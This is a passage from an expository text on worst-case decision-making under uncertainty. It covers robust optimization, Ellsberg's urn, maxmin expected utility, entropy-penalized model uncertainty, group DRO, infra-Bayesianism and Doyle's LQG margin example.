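Linear programming duality avoids the list. Write cⱼ for dⱼ|xⱼ|, the most that coefficient j can add to the total. The opponent chooses numbers zⱼ between 0 and 1, whose sum may not exceed Γ, to make the sum of all cⱼzⱼ as large as possible. Now take any non-negative numbers λ and μ₁, …, μₙ such that λ + μⱼ ≥ cⱼ for every j. Whatever the opponent chooses,

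sum of cⱼzⱼ ≤ λ × (sum of zⱼ) + sum of μⱼzⱼ ≤ Γλ + sum of μⱼ

The right-hand side no longer contains the opponent's choice. Any λ and μⱼ that meet the condition therefore prove that a reserve of Γλ plus the sum of the μⱼ is large enough, and the duality theorem adds that the best such proof gives exactly the worst case. The planner can replace the robust constraint with

expected total + Γλ + sum of μⱼ ≤ b, where λ + μⱼ ≥ dⱼ|xⱼ| for every j

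and let the solver choose the plan and the proof together. The absolute values cause no trouble, since |xⱼ| can be replaced by an extra variable that must be at least xⱼ and at least −xⱼ. The result is an ordinary linear program, only somewhat larger than the original.

Ben-Tal and Nemirovski apply the same argument to a wide class of sets. If linear inequalities describe the uncertainty set, the robust counterpart of a linear program is also a linear program. Ellipsoids lead to a conic quadratic program, which contains square roots like the one above. Sets described by matrix inequalities lead to a semidefinite program. Solvers handle all three types efficiently, and the size of the robust problem grows only polynomially with the size of the original.

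Robust counterparts can be harder to solve outside linear programming. With quadratic constraints, the robust counterpart can be NP-hard even when the errors lie in a simple box, so no efficient exact method is known and probably none exists. Ben-Tal and Nemirovski then solve an easier, more cautious problem. Every plan that satisfies its constraints is robust, though some robust plans violate them. Those plans would stop being robust if the errors grew by a certain factor, which is at most π/2 (about 1.57) for convex quadratic constraints with errors in a box. Ben-Tal and Nemirovski find that acceptable because planners seldom know the size of the errors more precisely than that.

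### A reserve for 100 errors

In the simplest case, a constraint contains 100 equal terms, each of which can err by 1 in either direction. Full protection requires a reserve of 100, but with a budget of Γ the reserve is only Γ.

If the errors are independent and symmetric around zero, a reserve of Γ fails with probability at most exp(−Γ²/2n), where n is the number of terms. The proof starts from the fact that, for a symmetric error ξ between −1 and 1 and any positive number s, the average of exp(sξ) is at most exp(s²/2). Because the errors are independent, the average of exp(s × total error) is the product of n such averages, which is at most exp(ns²/2). The probability that the total error is Γ or more is therefore at most exp(ns²/2 − sΓ). Setting s = Γ/n minimizes this bound and gives exp(−Γ²/2n).

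For 100 terms, a reserve of 30 limits the risk to exp(−4.5), or about 1.1 percent, and a reserve of 40 limits it to exp(−8), or about 0.03 percent. The planner therefore avoids nearly all the risk with less than half of the full reserve. The actual risk is often lower than these bounds. Bertsimas and Sim also give a sharper bound, which is about 0.18 percent for a reserve of 30. If the errors are spread evenly between −1 and 1, the risk at that reserve is roughly one in ten million.

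With equal terms, an ellipsoid with an Ω of 3 also reserves 30. The sets differ when some coefficients are much less certain than others:

| Possible errors | Box | Budget, Γ = 30 | Ellipsoid, Ω = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 of size 1 | 100 | 30 | 30 |
| 10 of size 5 and 90 of size 0.5 | 95 | 60 | 49.5 |
| 1 of size 20 and 99 of size 1 | 119 | 49 | 67 |

For independent, symmetric errors, the budget and the ellipsoid both keep the chance of failure below 1.1 percent in every row. The budget is wasteful when several errors are large, because all of them can reach their worst values together. With one very large error, the ellipsoid is wasteful because it allows that coefficient to stray three times as far as it can in reality. Planners can correct this by using the overlap of the ellipsoid and a box.

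All of the saving comes from errors that cancel. An opponent who could coordinate the errors would push all 100 coefficients the wrong way, and a reserve of 30 or 40 would certainly fail. A shared cause, such as a badly calibrated scale, could do the same without malice. Suppose there is a 5 percent chance that one such cause moves every coefficient by a full unit in the same direction, and that this direction is as likely to be harmful as harmless. The total error then reaches 100 with a probability of 2.5 percent, about 75 times the 0.03 percent bound for a reserve of 40. No reserve below 100 would remove this risk.

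The budget does give one guarantee that needs no probabilities. If an opponent can tamper with at most 30 of the 100 coefficients and the others stay at their expected values, a reserve of 30 is always enough, whichever ones the opponent chooses. A planner who fears an intelligent opponent should therefore set Γ to the number of coefficients that opponent can change, and ignore the exponential bound.

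### Small errors in standard problems

Engineers traditionally ignored errors of a fraction of a percent. Ben-Tal and Nemirovski (2000), in *Robust solutions of Linear Programming problems contaminated with uncertain data*, tested this habit on 90 linear programs from NETLIB, a public library of test problems for solvers.

One of these problems, PILOT4, has 1,000 variables and 410 constraints. Constraint 372 requires a weighted sum of variables to be at least 23.387. Most of its coefficients are numbers like −8.598819, which look like measurements of a technical process, and Ben-Tal and Nemirovski doubted that anyone could know them to more than three or four digits. If these coefficients are off by 0.1 percent in the worst direction, the ordinary optimal solution makes the sum fall short of 23.387 by 450 percent of that number. With random errors of that size, the shortfall is at least 150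 percent with a probability of 0.18.

This happens because the required 23.4 is a small difference between two large numbers. At the optimum, the uncertain terms in the constraint add up to about −104,935, and a single exact term adds 104,958. A change of 0.1% in the uncertain sum is about 105, or about four and a half times the required amount.

Ben-Tal and Nemirovski had to guess which coefficients in the 90 problems were uncertain. They treated simple fractions and all coefficients in equations as exact, and perturbed the rest at random by 0.01 percent. In 13 problems, the ordinary solution then violated some constraint by more than 50 percent of its right-hand side, and in six of those by more than 100 percent.

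Ben-Tal and Nemirovski protected the robust solutions against errors of 0.1 percent, ten times the size used in the test, and surprisingly never lost more than 1 percent of the objective. Boxes and ellipsoids gave similar results. These problems evidently had many solutions of almost the same quality, and the solver used only the expected data, so it did not distinguish fragile solutions from robust ones.

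Nobody asked the people who built the models which numbers were actually uncertain, so the test's result of 13 out of 90 is not an estimate of how often real plans fail. The test does show that an optimal solution can be this fragile and that the solver's output gives no warning of it. Protection worsened the objective value only slightly, but that finding is for small errors and may not hold for a demand forecast that could be wrong by 30 percent.

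### The price of robustness

The price of robustness is the performance a planner gives up under expected conditions in return for protection. Bertsimas and Sim measured it on a knapsack problem, which involves choosing the most valuable set of items that fits within a weight limit. They used 200 items with expected weights between 20 and 29, and a limit of 4,000. Each item's actual weight could differ from its expected weight by up to 10 percent.

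Without protection, the best selection was worth 5,592. Full protection reduced this to 5,283, a loss of 5.5 percent. With a Γ of 36.8, the value was 5,506, a loss of 1.54 percent, and their sharper bound put the chance of exceeding the weight limit at no more than 0.57 percent. The simpler bound, exp(−Γ²/2n), gives 3.4 percent for the same selection. The planner thus keeps most of the value that full protection would give up, but both bounds assume that the errors in the weights are independent. If one faulty scale weighed all the items, the bounds would not apply and could not justify choosing 36.8.

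Full protection was not ruinous either. It cost 5.5 percent for errors of 10 percent, because the items that the planner had to leave out were the least valuable for their weight. The price depends on what the next-best plans look like, and engineering designs vary widely in this respect. Ben-Tal and Nemirovski report three cases, scored so that lower numbers are better:

| Design | Ordinary, no errors | Ordinary, with errors | Robust, no errors | Robust, with errors |
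|---|---|---|---|---|
| Antenna, largest stray signal | 0.018 | 97 to 536 | 0.065 | 0.065 to 0.066 |
| Antenna, distance from ideal pattern | 0.014 | 0.17 to 0.89 | 0.025 | 0.025 |
| Truss, flexibility under load | 1.000 | above 3,360 | 1.002 | 1.003 |

The antenna has 40 concentric rings, and the engineer chooses how strongly to amplify each. She wants a nearly uniform signal in a narrow cone and as little as possible elsewhere. The errors in the table are random deviations of at most 0.1 percent in the amplification. They ruin the ordinary design for the same reason as in PILOT4. An error of 0.1 percent can produce a stray signal of 536 only if the magnitudes of the rings' contributions total more than half a million and the contributions almost entirely cancel each other.

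For the stray signal, the robust design in the table uses an ellipsoid. A box gives 0.110. Ben-Tal and Nemirovski found that both designs still worked when the errors were twenty times larger than planned, although the ellipsoidal one then violated a constraint slightly. On paper, the ellipsoidal design is more than three times worse than the ordinary one, but the comparison with 0.018 overstates what the engineer loses because no one can build the ordinary design exactly.

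The truss is a frame of thin bars that should bend as little as possible under a given main load. The ordinary design is rigid under that load but very weak under others. A force one hundredth as large, applied in the wrong place, bends it 17 times as much as the main load does. To make the truss robust, Ben-Tal and Nemirovski let the opponent add loads of up to a tenth of the main one at any joint. The resulting design bends only 0.24 percent more under the main load than the ordinary one.

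Before deciding whether to protect against errors, a planner can therefore solve the problem for several sizes of uncertainty set and see how quickly the objective worsens as the set grows. If it hardly changes, as with the truss, even a small chance of trouble justifies the protection. If it worsens quickly, she needs to know more about the errors, which she can't learn from the worst-case method.

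### Building the set from data

Ben-Tal and Nemirovski list choosing a reasonable uncertainty set as one of the method's two main challenges, along with computation. Past records are the natural place to start. Suppose a planner has 99 earlier values of a coefficient, and the next value will come from the same process. The next value is equally likely to have any rank among the 100, so it has a 2 percent chance of falling outside the range of the earlier values.

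Building a box from the range of past values works badly when a constraint has many coefficients. If a constraint has 100 independent coefficients and the planner takes the range of 99 earlier values for each, the box contains all 100 new values only 13 percent of the time. Even so, the reserve calculated from this box will usually be far too large, because the constraint is violated only if most of the errors go the wrong way together. The data can therefore be likely to fall outside the box even when the plan is very unlikely to fail. A planner who enlarges the box until it nearly always contains the data will hold a larger reserve than she needs.

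She can instead use the records to calculate what the total would have been under her plan in each of 99 past periods, and set the limit at the largest of these totals. The next total has a 1 percent chance of exceeding that limit. The calculation includes any tendency of the coefficients to rise and fall together, so the method does not require them to be independent.

It does depend on her having chosen the plan without looking at those records. A solver that searches thousands of plans for one with low past totals will tend to return a plan that was lucky in those particular periods, and the 1 percent no longer holds. The usual precaution is to choose the plan with one part of the records and set the reserve with the rest. No division of the records helps if the process itself changes, least of all if it changes in response to the plan. (Other methods let the opponent choose the probability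 distribution of the errors, or disturb a system repeatedly over time.)

### The info-gap dispute

The engineer Yakov Ben-Haim developed info-gap theory for planners who know what result they need but not how large the errors in their estimates might be. The planner starts with a best estimate and defines uncertainty sets around it that grow as a number α increases. A plan's robustness is the largest α at which it meets the requirement everywhere in the set, and the planner chooses the most robust plan.

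Sniedovich (2007), in *The Art and Science of Modeling Decision-Making Under Severe Uncertainty*, works through a small version of one of Ben-Haim's own examples. An investor divides one unit of money between two securities and needs a final value of at least 10. Her estimates of what a unit of each will be worth are 16 and 14, and the uncertainty sets are discs of radius α around that pair. If she puts a share d in the first security, the worst value in the disc is

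16d + 14(1 − d) − α√(d² + (1 − d)²)

Setting this equal to 10 and solving for α gives the robustness of each division. The robustness is 6 if she puts everything in the first security, and peaks at about 7.2 if she puts three fifths there.

Ben-Haim presented info-gap as radically different from all existing theories of decision under uncertainty. Sniedovich replied that it was a case of Wald's maximin. In his proof, the planner chooses both a plan and a radius α, and nature then picks a point in the disc of that radius. The payoff is α if the requirement holds at that point and 0 if it does not. The best payoff the planner can guarantee therefore equals the greatest robustness.

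According to Sniedovich, Ben-Haim answers that an info-gap model contains no worst case and therefore cannot be a maximin model. The whole series of sets does lack a worst case, because the radius has no upper limit and for any bad outcome there is a larger disc with a worse one. But the definition of robustness uses only the worst outcome within one disc at a time, and each disc has one, so Sniedovich is right about the mathematics.

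Ben-Haim still has a point that the two methods require the planner to know different things. An investor who uses maximin with a fixed disc has to choose its radius beforehand. With a radius of 2 or less, she puts everything in the first security, and with a very large one, she divides her money almost equally. At a radius of about 7.2, she chooses the info-gap division, and her guaranteed value is exactly 10. Any info-gap choice matches a maximin choice for some radius, but the info-gap investor finds that radius by stating her requirement.

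Sniedovich's more serious objection is that the analysis is local. The investor's result would be the same whether the possible values filled a disc of radius slightly over 7.2 around her estimate or the entire plane. But the result depends on the estimate. If she had started from 20 and 20, she would have divided her money equally and found a robustness of about 14.1. Under severe uncertainty the estimate is likely to be badly wrong, so Sniedovich sees no reason to trust a plan because it works near the estimate. He accepts that good data may justify the estimate, but says the uncertainty is then no longer severe.

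He considers robust optimization much more global than this, but the contrast is weaker than he suggests. The sets in the NETLIB test were also small neighbourhoods of an estimate, with errors of a tenth of a percent. There was reason to believe that the true coefficients lay close to the printed ones, and the investor needs a similar reason to trust her estimates. A robustness of 7.2 is reassuring if securities like hers seldom miss their estimates by more than 3, but not if they often miss by 20.

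## Worst-case choice when probabilities are uncertain

Most decision makers know something about the probabilities they face, which Wald's rule ignores, but not the exact values that Savage's theory requires. A buyer may know that a supplier fails between 1 and 5 percent of the time but be unable to narrow the range. In the methods below, the imagined opponent picks a probability distribution from those the decision maker considers possible, and chance then determines the state of nature. This opponent is weaker than Wald's because he can make a bad state more likely but usually cannot make it certain.

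### Ellsberg's urn

Ellsberg (1961), in *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms*, described an urn that holds 90 balls. Thirty are red, and the other 60 are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. A player draws one ball and wins $100 if it has the right colour:

| Bet | Winning balls |
|---|---|
| Red | 30 |
| Black | 0 to 60 |
| Red or yellow | 30 to 90 |
| Black or yellow | 60 |

Most people Ellsberg asked preferred betting on red to betting on black, but "black or yellow" to "red or yellow". No probabilities fit both choices, because someone who prefers red to black must think red more likely, and adding the chance of yellow to both sides makes "red or yellow" the better bet. The choices violate Savage's sure-thing principle, under which the choice between two acts should not depend on states where both pay the same. Milnor's column linearity is nearly the same idea.

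The older rules for choice without probabilities do not explain the pattern either. Each bet pays $100 at best and nothing at worst, so Wald's and Hurwicz's rules rank all four equally. Minimax regret treats the choice between red and black the same as the choice between "red or yellow" and "black or yellow", because the regrets are the same in both.

Ellsberg collected these answers informally, but he cited a controlled experiment by John Chipman that supported a similar finding with two urns. Some economists, including Paul Samuelson, kept to Savage's axioms. Others broke them and still wanted to after thinking it over. Ellsberg reports that Savage himself was in this second group "when last tested".

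Ellsberg's explanation was that people care how good their information about the odds is, a quality he called ambiguity. A player might estimate that each colour has a probability of one third and yet have little confidence in the figures for black and yellow. Ellsberg gave her a rule that puts weight ρ on the expected payoff under her best estimate, and weight 1 − ρ on the lowest expected payoff under any distribution she finds reasonable. If the prize counts as 6, to keep the numbers simple, the bets score as follows:

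| Bet | Best estimate | Lowest | Score, ρ = 1/4 | Score, ρ = 3/4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Black | 2 | 0 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Red or yellow | 4 | 2 | 2.5 | 3.5 |
| Black or yellow | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

Both weights reproduce the common choices. If the player draws some sample balls and grows more confident, ρ rises and the differences shrink.

A follower of Savage would object that this player counts the bad possibilities twice, since her best estimate already includes them. Ellsberg's practical answer was that when she has little evidence for that estimate, the rule leads her to acts whose expected payoff hardly depends on it, and she gives up little expected payoff as judged by the estimate itself. He called this conservatism rather than pessimism, because she does not expect the worst. He also saw that the rule favours familiar policies over new ones, even when the familiar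 policy is very risky. He added that people's confidence in the familiar odds may come from overlooking some of the dangers.

### A set of priors

Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler turned the worst-case part of this idea into a general theory. In Gilboa and Schmeidler (1986), *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior*, which a journal published in 1989, the decision maker has a utility function u and a set C of priors. She values an act f at

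V(f) = minimum over P in C of the expected utility of f under P

and chooses the act with the highest value. If C contains a single prior, this is ordinary expected utility. If C contains every distribution over the states, it is Wald's maximin. Ellsberg's rule is also a special case. With ρ = 1/4, it amounts to moving every reasonable distribution a quarter of the way towards the best estimate, so that the chance of black ranges from 1/12 to 7/12. The lowest expected payoff of a bet on black is then 6/12, which is the 0.5 in the table.

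The theory differs from expected utility in one axiom, independence. Suppose someone prefers act f to act g. Under the usual axiom, she must also prefer a coin toss between f and any third act h to a coin toss between g and h. Gilboa and Schmeidler require this only when h has the same payoff in every state, and they call the weaker axiom certainty-independence.

The urn shows why they weakened the independence axiom. A bet on black and a bet on yellow are equally good, and each has a worst-case expected payoff of zero. A coin toss between them wins with probability 1/3 whatever the urn contains, because each of the 60 black or yellow balls has a one-half chance of winning. The toss is therefore worth $33.33. Under full independence, it could be worth no more than either bet, since replacing black with the equally good yellow would not change its value, and a toss between yellow and yellow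 is just a bet on yellow. Certainty-independence applies only to mixing with a constant payoff, which provides no such hedge, so it allows a preference for hedging.

Gilboa and Schmeidler add an axiom called uncertainty aversion, under which a mixture of two equally good acts is never worse than either. It resembles Milnor's convexity axiom. Together with a complete and transitive ranking, continuity and a preference for acts that pay more in every state, the two axioms are equivalent to the formula above. The decision maker's choices determine C uniquely unless she is indifferent between all acts.

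The theorem does not specify which set of distributions, C, the decision maker should use. Suppose that an urn has 100 red and black balls in unknown proportion, and she includes every possible proportion in C. A bet on red is then worth nothing to her, because in the worst case the urn has no red balls, so she would rather bet on red from an urn known to contain one red ball and 99 black ones. Hardly anyone would do this. Many of Ellsberg's subjects still preferred the known bet after he made its odds slightly worse, but he expected them to switch at some point. To get a usable C, she therefore has to leave out some distributions that she cannot strictly rule out, and choosing which ones takes the kind of judgment that the theory was meant to make unnecessary.

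### Plans that change with the news

The theory has problems when information arrives between two decisions. *The Subjective Approach to Ambiguity* (Al-Najjar and Weinstein, 2008) gives several examples based on an urn like Ellsberg's. The versions here use Ellsberg's colours and prizes.

A player will collect $100 if the ball is yellow. If it is not, someone will tell her so, and she will bet on red or black. Beforehand she plans to choose black, because "black or yellow" guarantees an expected $66.67 and "red or yellow" only $33.33. When she learns that the ball is not yellow, she updates every prior in her set by Bayes' rule. The chance of red now lies between 1/3 and 1. Red is therefore worth at least $33.33 and black may be worth nothing, so she switches to red.

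The reversal happens because the imagined opponent picks the urn's contents twice. After the news, he picks an urn with no black balls. Before the news, the 60 yellow balls in that urn would have given the player a two-in-three chance of winning, a disadvantage to the opponent that the updated calculation leaves out.

In Al-Najjar and Weinstein's analysis, if the player does not foresee the switch, she may pay a small fee for the opportunity to carry out her plan. She then ends up with "red or yellow" minus the fee, although she could have had it for nothing. If she foresees the switch, she will prefer not to hear the news, and by her own valuation would pay up to $33.33 to avoid it. Al-Najjar and Weinstein think that a statistician who refuses to look at free data should be embarrassed.

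Eran Hanany and Peter Klibanoff proposed that, after hearing the news, she keep to her plan by discarding the priors that would make her abandon it. This creates another problem. Suppose that yellow pays nothing unless she spends $30 beforehand to raise its prize to $100. If she pays, her best plan is to bet on black, with a guaranteed expected gain of $36.67. If the price were $40, she would not pay, and would bet on red for $33.33. In both cases she may later hear that the ball is not yellow and face the same choice between red and black, yet she bets on black only if she has paid. Al-Najjar and Weinstein compare this to the mistake of letting sunk costs influence a decision, but her choice depends on the yellow prize, which she can no longer win. She would also bet on black if she had received that prize for free.

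Siniscalchi (2009), in *Two out of three ain't bad*, replies that no theory can fully meet three conditions at once: allowing any attitude to ambiguity, letting choices depend only on what can still happen, and making people carry out their plans. He agrees that a player who fails to foresee her own switch is irrational, but he regards the other drawbacks as trade-offs that a reasonable person may accept on reflection.

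His best argument is about refusing information. The player who avoids the news gives up information, but she also makes sure that she can carry out her plan. If she could bind herself to a plan, the news could never hurt her, because she could plan to ignore it. In a variant of the example, she must choose between "red or yellow" and black alone unless she hears whether the ball is yellow. With the news and a binding plan, she could raise her guarantee from $33.33 to $66.67. Without a binding plan, she would switch to red and be back at $33.33, so her inability to commit exactly cancels the value of the news.

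Siniscalchi is right that the player does not dislike information in itself. Her kind of inconsistency still harms anyone who cannot commit to a plan, but an engineer avoids that harm by writing the whole plan into a controller beforehand and not letting it recalculate.

Larry Epstein and Martin Schneider instead restricted the set of priors. Their condition, called rectangularity, lets the opponent combine the chance of yellow from one prior with the chance of red, given that the ball is not yellow, from another. Al-Najjar and Weinstein show that Ellsberg's urn does not satisfy it. Enlarging the set until it does would allow the chance of red to be anything between 1/9 and 1, instead of exactly 1/3. The player would then plan on "red or yellow" from the start and never switch, but she would be ignoring the one thing she knows about the urn, that a third of the balls are red.

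Al-Najjar and Weinstein suspect that Ellsberg's subjects were misapplying a good habit. People who offer bets usually know something the other side doesn't, so buyers of used cars and bettors on horses are right to assume that someone may have set the odds against them. In their view, the same caution is a mistake when nobody can manipulate the urn. Ellsberg had already noticed that his subjects might wonder whether the experimenter had rigged it. This account explains a first reaction better than it explains why people who understood the axioms kept their choices after reflection, though Ellsberg's informal survey is weak evidence of how common that was.

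### Penalties for distorting a model

Economists who advise central banks often have a model that they only partly trust. *Millions and Billions of Martingales* (Hansen and Sargent, 2019) separates three kinds of uncertainty that they face. Risk is uncertainty about outcomes when a model gives their probabilities. Ambiguity is uncertainty about how much weight to give each of several models. Misspecification means that the models have unknown flaws.

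To deal with such flaws, Lars Peter Hansen and Thomas Sargent adapted a game from robust control. The decision maker starts from a reference model P. The opponent may replace it with another distribution Q, but he pays a penalty that grows with the relative entropy

D(Q‖P) = sum over all states of Q × log(Q/P)

Relative entropy is zero if Q equals P and positive otherwise. For a loss L, the opponent maximizes

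expected loss under Q − θ D(Q‖P)

A decision maker who trusts the model sets a large θ, which penalizes distortion heavily. Alternatively, the decision maker can let the opponent choose freely among all distributions with D(Q‖P) ≤ η, a relative-entropy ball of radius η around the reference model.

One short calculation solves both problems. Let Z be the average of exp(L/θ) under P, and define a new distribution R by multiplying the probability of each state by exp(L/θ)/Z. This raises the probability of states with large losses. Substituting R into the definition of relative entropy gives

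D(Q‖R) = D(Q‖P) − (expected loss under Q)/θ + log Z

Since D(Q‖R) cannot be negative, for every Q

expected loss under Q ≤ θ D(Q‖P) + θ log Z

The two sides are equal if Q is R. The opponent who pays the penalty therefore chooses R, and achieves θ log Z. For the ball, D(Q‖P) is at most η, so no permitted distribution has an expected loss above θη + θ log Z, whatever positive θ one uses. The best of these limits is the exact worst case:

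worst expected loss = minimum over θ > 0 of [θη + θ log Z]

because the opponent can reach it by choosing R with the θ that uses up his whole allowance. (If the allowance is so large that he can make the worst outcome certain, the formula gives the worst loss itself, as θ approaches zero.) As with the budget of errors in robust optimization, duality replaces a search over infinitely many choices by the opponent with a single extra variable.

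Suppose that the reference model gives a 1 percent chance of losing 100 and otherwise no loss, so the expected loss is 1. With a radius of 0.05, the best θ is about 57, and the opponent multiplies the odds of a loss by exp(100/θ), or about 5.8. This raises the probability of a loss to about 5.5 percent and the expected loss to about 5.5. The formula gives the same expected loss, as the sum of θη, which is 2.85, and θ log Z, which is 2.66. With a radius of 0.01, the opponent could raise the probability to 2.7 percent, and with a radius of 0.5, to about 22 percent.

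The radius is related to how much data it takes to distinguish the true distribution from the reference model. If the true distribution lies at a distance of 0.05, each independent observation adds 0.05 on average to the logarithm of the odds in its favour over the reference model. Sixty observations add 3, which multiplies the odds by about 20. Someone with thousands of observations from a stable process therefore has little reason to worry about a distortion of this size.

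A radius that seems moderate for common events can allow very large relative changes in the probabilities of rare ones. If the reference probability is one in a million, the same radius of 0.05 lets the opponent raise it to about 0.64 percent, more than 6,000 times as high. But if the model gives a state zero probability, no finite radius lets the opponent give it a positive one.

Changing the stakes affects the ball and the penalty differently. If the loss in the example doubles to 200, an opponent limited to a ball of radius 0.05 still raises its probability to 5.5 percent. An opponent facing a penalty with θ fixed at 57 raises it to 25 percent, because each increase in the probability now adds more to the expected loss. A relative-entropy ball is one of the sets that Gilboa and Schmeidler's theorem allows. The penalty violates certainty-independence, since mixing an act with a constant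 payoff shrinks the stakes and so changes the distortion.

The penalized value θ log Z is also what a very risk-averse person with an exponential utility function would calculate if she trusted the model completely, so nobody can tell from a single choice whether a decision maker distrusts the model or dislikes risk. For models with linear dynamics and quadratic losses, Hansen and Sargent show in *"Certainty Equivalence" and "Model Uncertainty"* that the decision maker can still find the best policy as if she knew the future and then replace the unknown values with forecasts, which are the only part that her doubts about the model change.

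### Sims's objection

Sims, in *Pitfalls of a Minimax Approach to Model Uncertainty*, accepted worst-case methods as "appealing shortcut approximations" but denied that they improve on decisions based on Savage's axioms. He also complained that the literature on these methods confuses how people decide with how they ought to decide. His view implies that a central banker should ideally put probabilities on the ways her model could be wrong. If that is too hard, she may use the worst case to get an answer quickly, but she has no reason to keep that answer if the beliefs behind it look silly.

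She can check those beliefs by working out the distribution the opponent chose. In the example, she would ask whether a 5.5 percent chance of the loss is credible. Kuester and Wieland (2005), in *Insurance Policies for Monetary Policy in the Euro Area*, did this kind of check with four models that the European Central Bank used for policy analysis. They found that the minimax policy lowered expected performance only moderately. They also calculated which priors over the four models would lead a Bayesian to the same policy. These priors strongly favored one model, so a bank that adopted the policy as neutral insurance would in effect be favoring that model too.

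Hansen and Sargent can answer that Sims's ideal requires a list of possible flaws, which an adviser worried about misspecification does not have. Their *Risk, Ambiguity, and Misspecification* therefore presents robust control as an addition to statistical decision theory. Their answer supports using robust control when the flaws are hard to list. It does not help the adviser choose θ or η, and Sims's check is still worth making after she has chosen.

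### Training against the worst group

The general method, which operations researchers call distributionally robust optimization, is to choose a plan that minimizes the worst expected loss over a set of distributions. In machine learning, the plan is a trained model, and the reference distribution is usually the training data. Ordinary training minimizes the average loss over the examples, while robust training minimizes the worst average loss an opponent could cause by reweighting them within limits.

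When a classifier's answers are scored only as right or wrong, guarding against the worst case in a relative-entropy ball around the training data doesn't change which classifier is best. The opponent raises a 1 percent error rate to 5.5 percent, as in the example above, and a 2 percent rate to more than that. The order of the classifiers never changes, so the one with the lowest ordinary error also has the lowest worst-case error. Hu, Niu and colleagues (2018) made this point in *Does Distributionally Robust Supervised Learning Give Robust Classifiers?* and concluded that the set of distributions needs more structure.

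Groups provide such structure. Sagawa, Koh and colleagues (2020), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, used a set of bird photographs in which 95 percent of the waterbirds appear in front of water and 95 percent of the landbirds in front of land. A classifier that uses only the background is right 95 percent of the time, but always wrong about a waterbird on land. Their method, group DRO, lets the opponent choose the weight of each group, so it minimizes the highest loss of any group. During training, the weight of a group grows exponentially with its loss, much as the probabilities of bad states do in the relative-entropy problem.

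At first the method did little for large neural networks. Such a network can fit every training example almost perfectly, even if it fails on new photographs from the rare group. The training loss is then nearly zero for every group, so the opponent gains almost nothing by choosing one group over another. When Sagawa and colleagues limited the fit with strong regularization or stopped training early, accuracy on the worst group rose by 10 to 40 percentage points on two image tasks and one language task, while average accuracy remained high.

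Later comparisons were less favourable to group DRO. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020), in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, tested methods on data from sources absent in training and found that carefully tuned ordinary training did about as well as any rival method, including group DRO. This is a harder test than the one group DRO was designed for, because the new source need not be a reweighted mix of the old ones. Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2022) stayed closer to the original problem in *Simple Data Balancing Achieves Competitive Worst-Group-Accuracy*. They got results similar to those of more elaborate methods by giving rare groups or classes more weight, or by discarding examples from the common ones. Information about groups mattered more for choosing which trained model to keep than for training.

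In *Change is Hard*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) compared 20 algorithms on 12 datasets and found that they helped with some kinds of shift between groups but not others. Together, these results suggest that much of the benefit comes from knowing which groups matter and checking the model on each of them. Training against a worst-case opponent adds less than it seemed to in the first results, and it cannot protect a group that nobody has labelled.

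### Infra-Bayesianism

The decision makers discussed so far have mostly faced a single choice or a fixed body of data. In 2020, Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel introduced infra-Bayesianism, a theory of learning agents that use sets of distributions, in a series of posts on the AI Alignment Forum. An ordinary Bayesian learner has good guarantees if one of its hypotheses describes the true environment. An agent that is part of a larger world cannot expect to have such a hypothesis, because a complete description of that world would be too big for it to store or compute.

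An infra-Bayesian hypothesis can be incomplete. For example, an agent might guess a long series of binary digits, getting one point for each correct guess. One hypothesis might specify only that every second digit is 0. It corresponds to the set of all distributions for which this is true. Kosoy and Appel call the opponent who picks from this set Murphy, after Murphy's law that whatever can go wrong will. The agent can guess 0 for every second digit and toss a coin for the others. As long as Murphy cannot foresee the tosses, the agent will be right three quarters of the time on average, however complicated the other digits are.

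To learn, the agent starts with a prior over several such hypotheses. Murphy picks a distribution from each set, and the agent chooses the policy with the highest average, weighted by the prior, of these worst cases. A collection of hypotheses is learnable if, whichever of them is true, the agent's long-run payoff approaches what it could have guaranteed if it had known that hypothesis from the start.

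Updating raises the problem that Al-Najjar and Weinstein found in Ellsberg's urn. Kosoy and Appel resolve it by having the agent keep to its original plan, which means it takes into account what it would have received in the cases that its observations have ruled out. If the agent would have won $100 on yellow and learns that the ball is not yellow, it compares $66.67 for black with $33.33 for red, and bets on black. If yellow would have paid nothing, it compares zero for black with $33.33 for red, and bets on red. Two agents with the same information can therefore choose differently because of prizes that neither can still win. Anyone who finds this absurd in a person will also object to it in this agent, but the approach ensures that the agent never pays to avoid information or abandons its own plan.

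In *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits*, Kosoy (2024) proved an upper bound on regret for a simple repeated version of the problem. In each round the agent picks one of several options, and an adversary picks the distribution of outcomes from a set attached to that option. At the start, the agent knows only the general form of these sets. Regret here is how far the agent falls short of the best guarantee it could have had if it had known the sets. This standard is modest if the adversary is really an indifferent environment. In the guessing game, for example, the remaining digits might alternate between 0 and 1, and the agent could keep tossing its coin forever unless one of its hypotheses described that pattern.

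## Robust control against disturbances over time

A farmer chooses a crop once a season, but an autopilot acts continuously, and each action changes the situation it faces next. In what control engineers call feedback, a controller measures a system, acts on it, and measures again. A disturbance, which is a push from outside such as a gust of wind, can upset this process. So can a model error, which is a difference between the real system and the equations used to design the controller. For example, the rudder might turn the aircraft 5 percent more than the equations predict. The system state is the system's current condition, such as the aircraft's position and speed. Unlike a state of nature, it changes from moment to moment, and the controller can influence it.

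### An optimal controller with almost no margin

By the 1970s, engineers could calculate the best controller for a linear system with normally distributed noise. In this controller, a filter estimates the system's state from noisy measurements, and a regulator multiplies the estimates by fixed numbers to set the control. If the regulator can measure the whole state directly, the system will still settle down when the control has anywhere from half to many times its expected effect.

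Doyle (1978), in *Guaranteed margins for LQG regulators*, asked which margins of this kind remain once the regulator has to rely on the filter. His abstract reads, in full, "There are none." His proof is a small example with two variables:

dx₁/dt = x₁ + x₂ + w

dx₂/dt = x₂ + mu + w

The controller chooses u and sees only a noisy measurement of x₁. The disturbance w is random noise of intensity σ, and the measurement noise has intensity 1. The engineer wants to keep q(x₁ + x₂)² + u² low on average. The number m is the strength of the control, which the engineer believes to be 1. Doyle showed that the loop is unstable if m is greater than

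1 + 1/(fd), where f = 2 + √(4 + q) and d = 2 + √(4 + σ)

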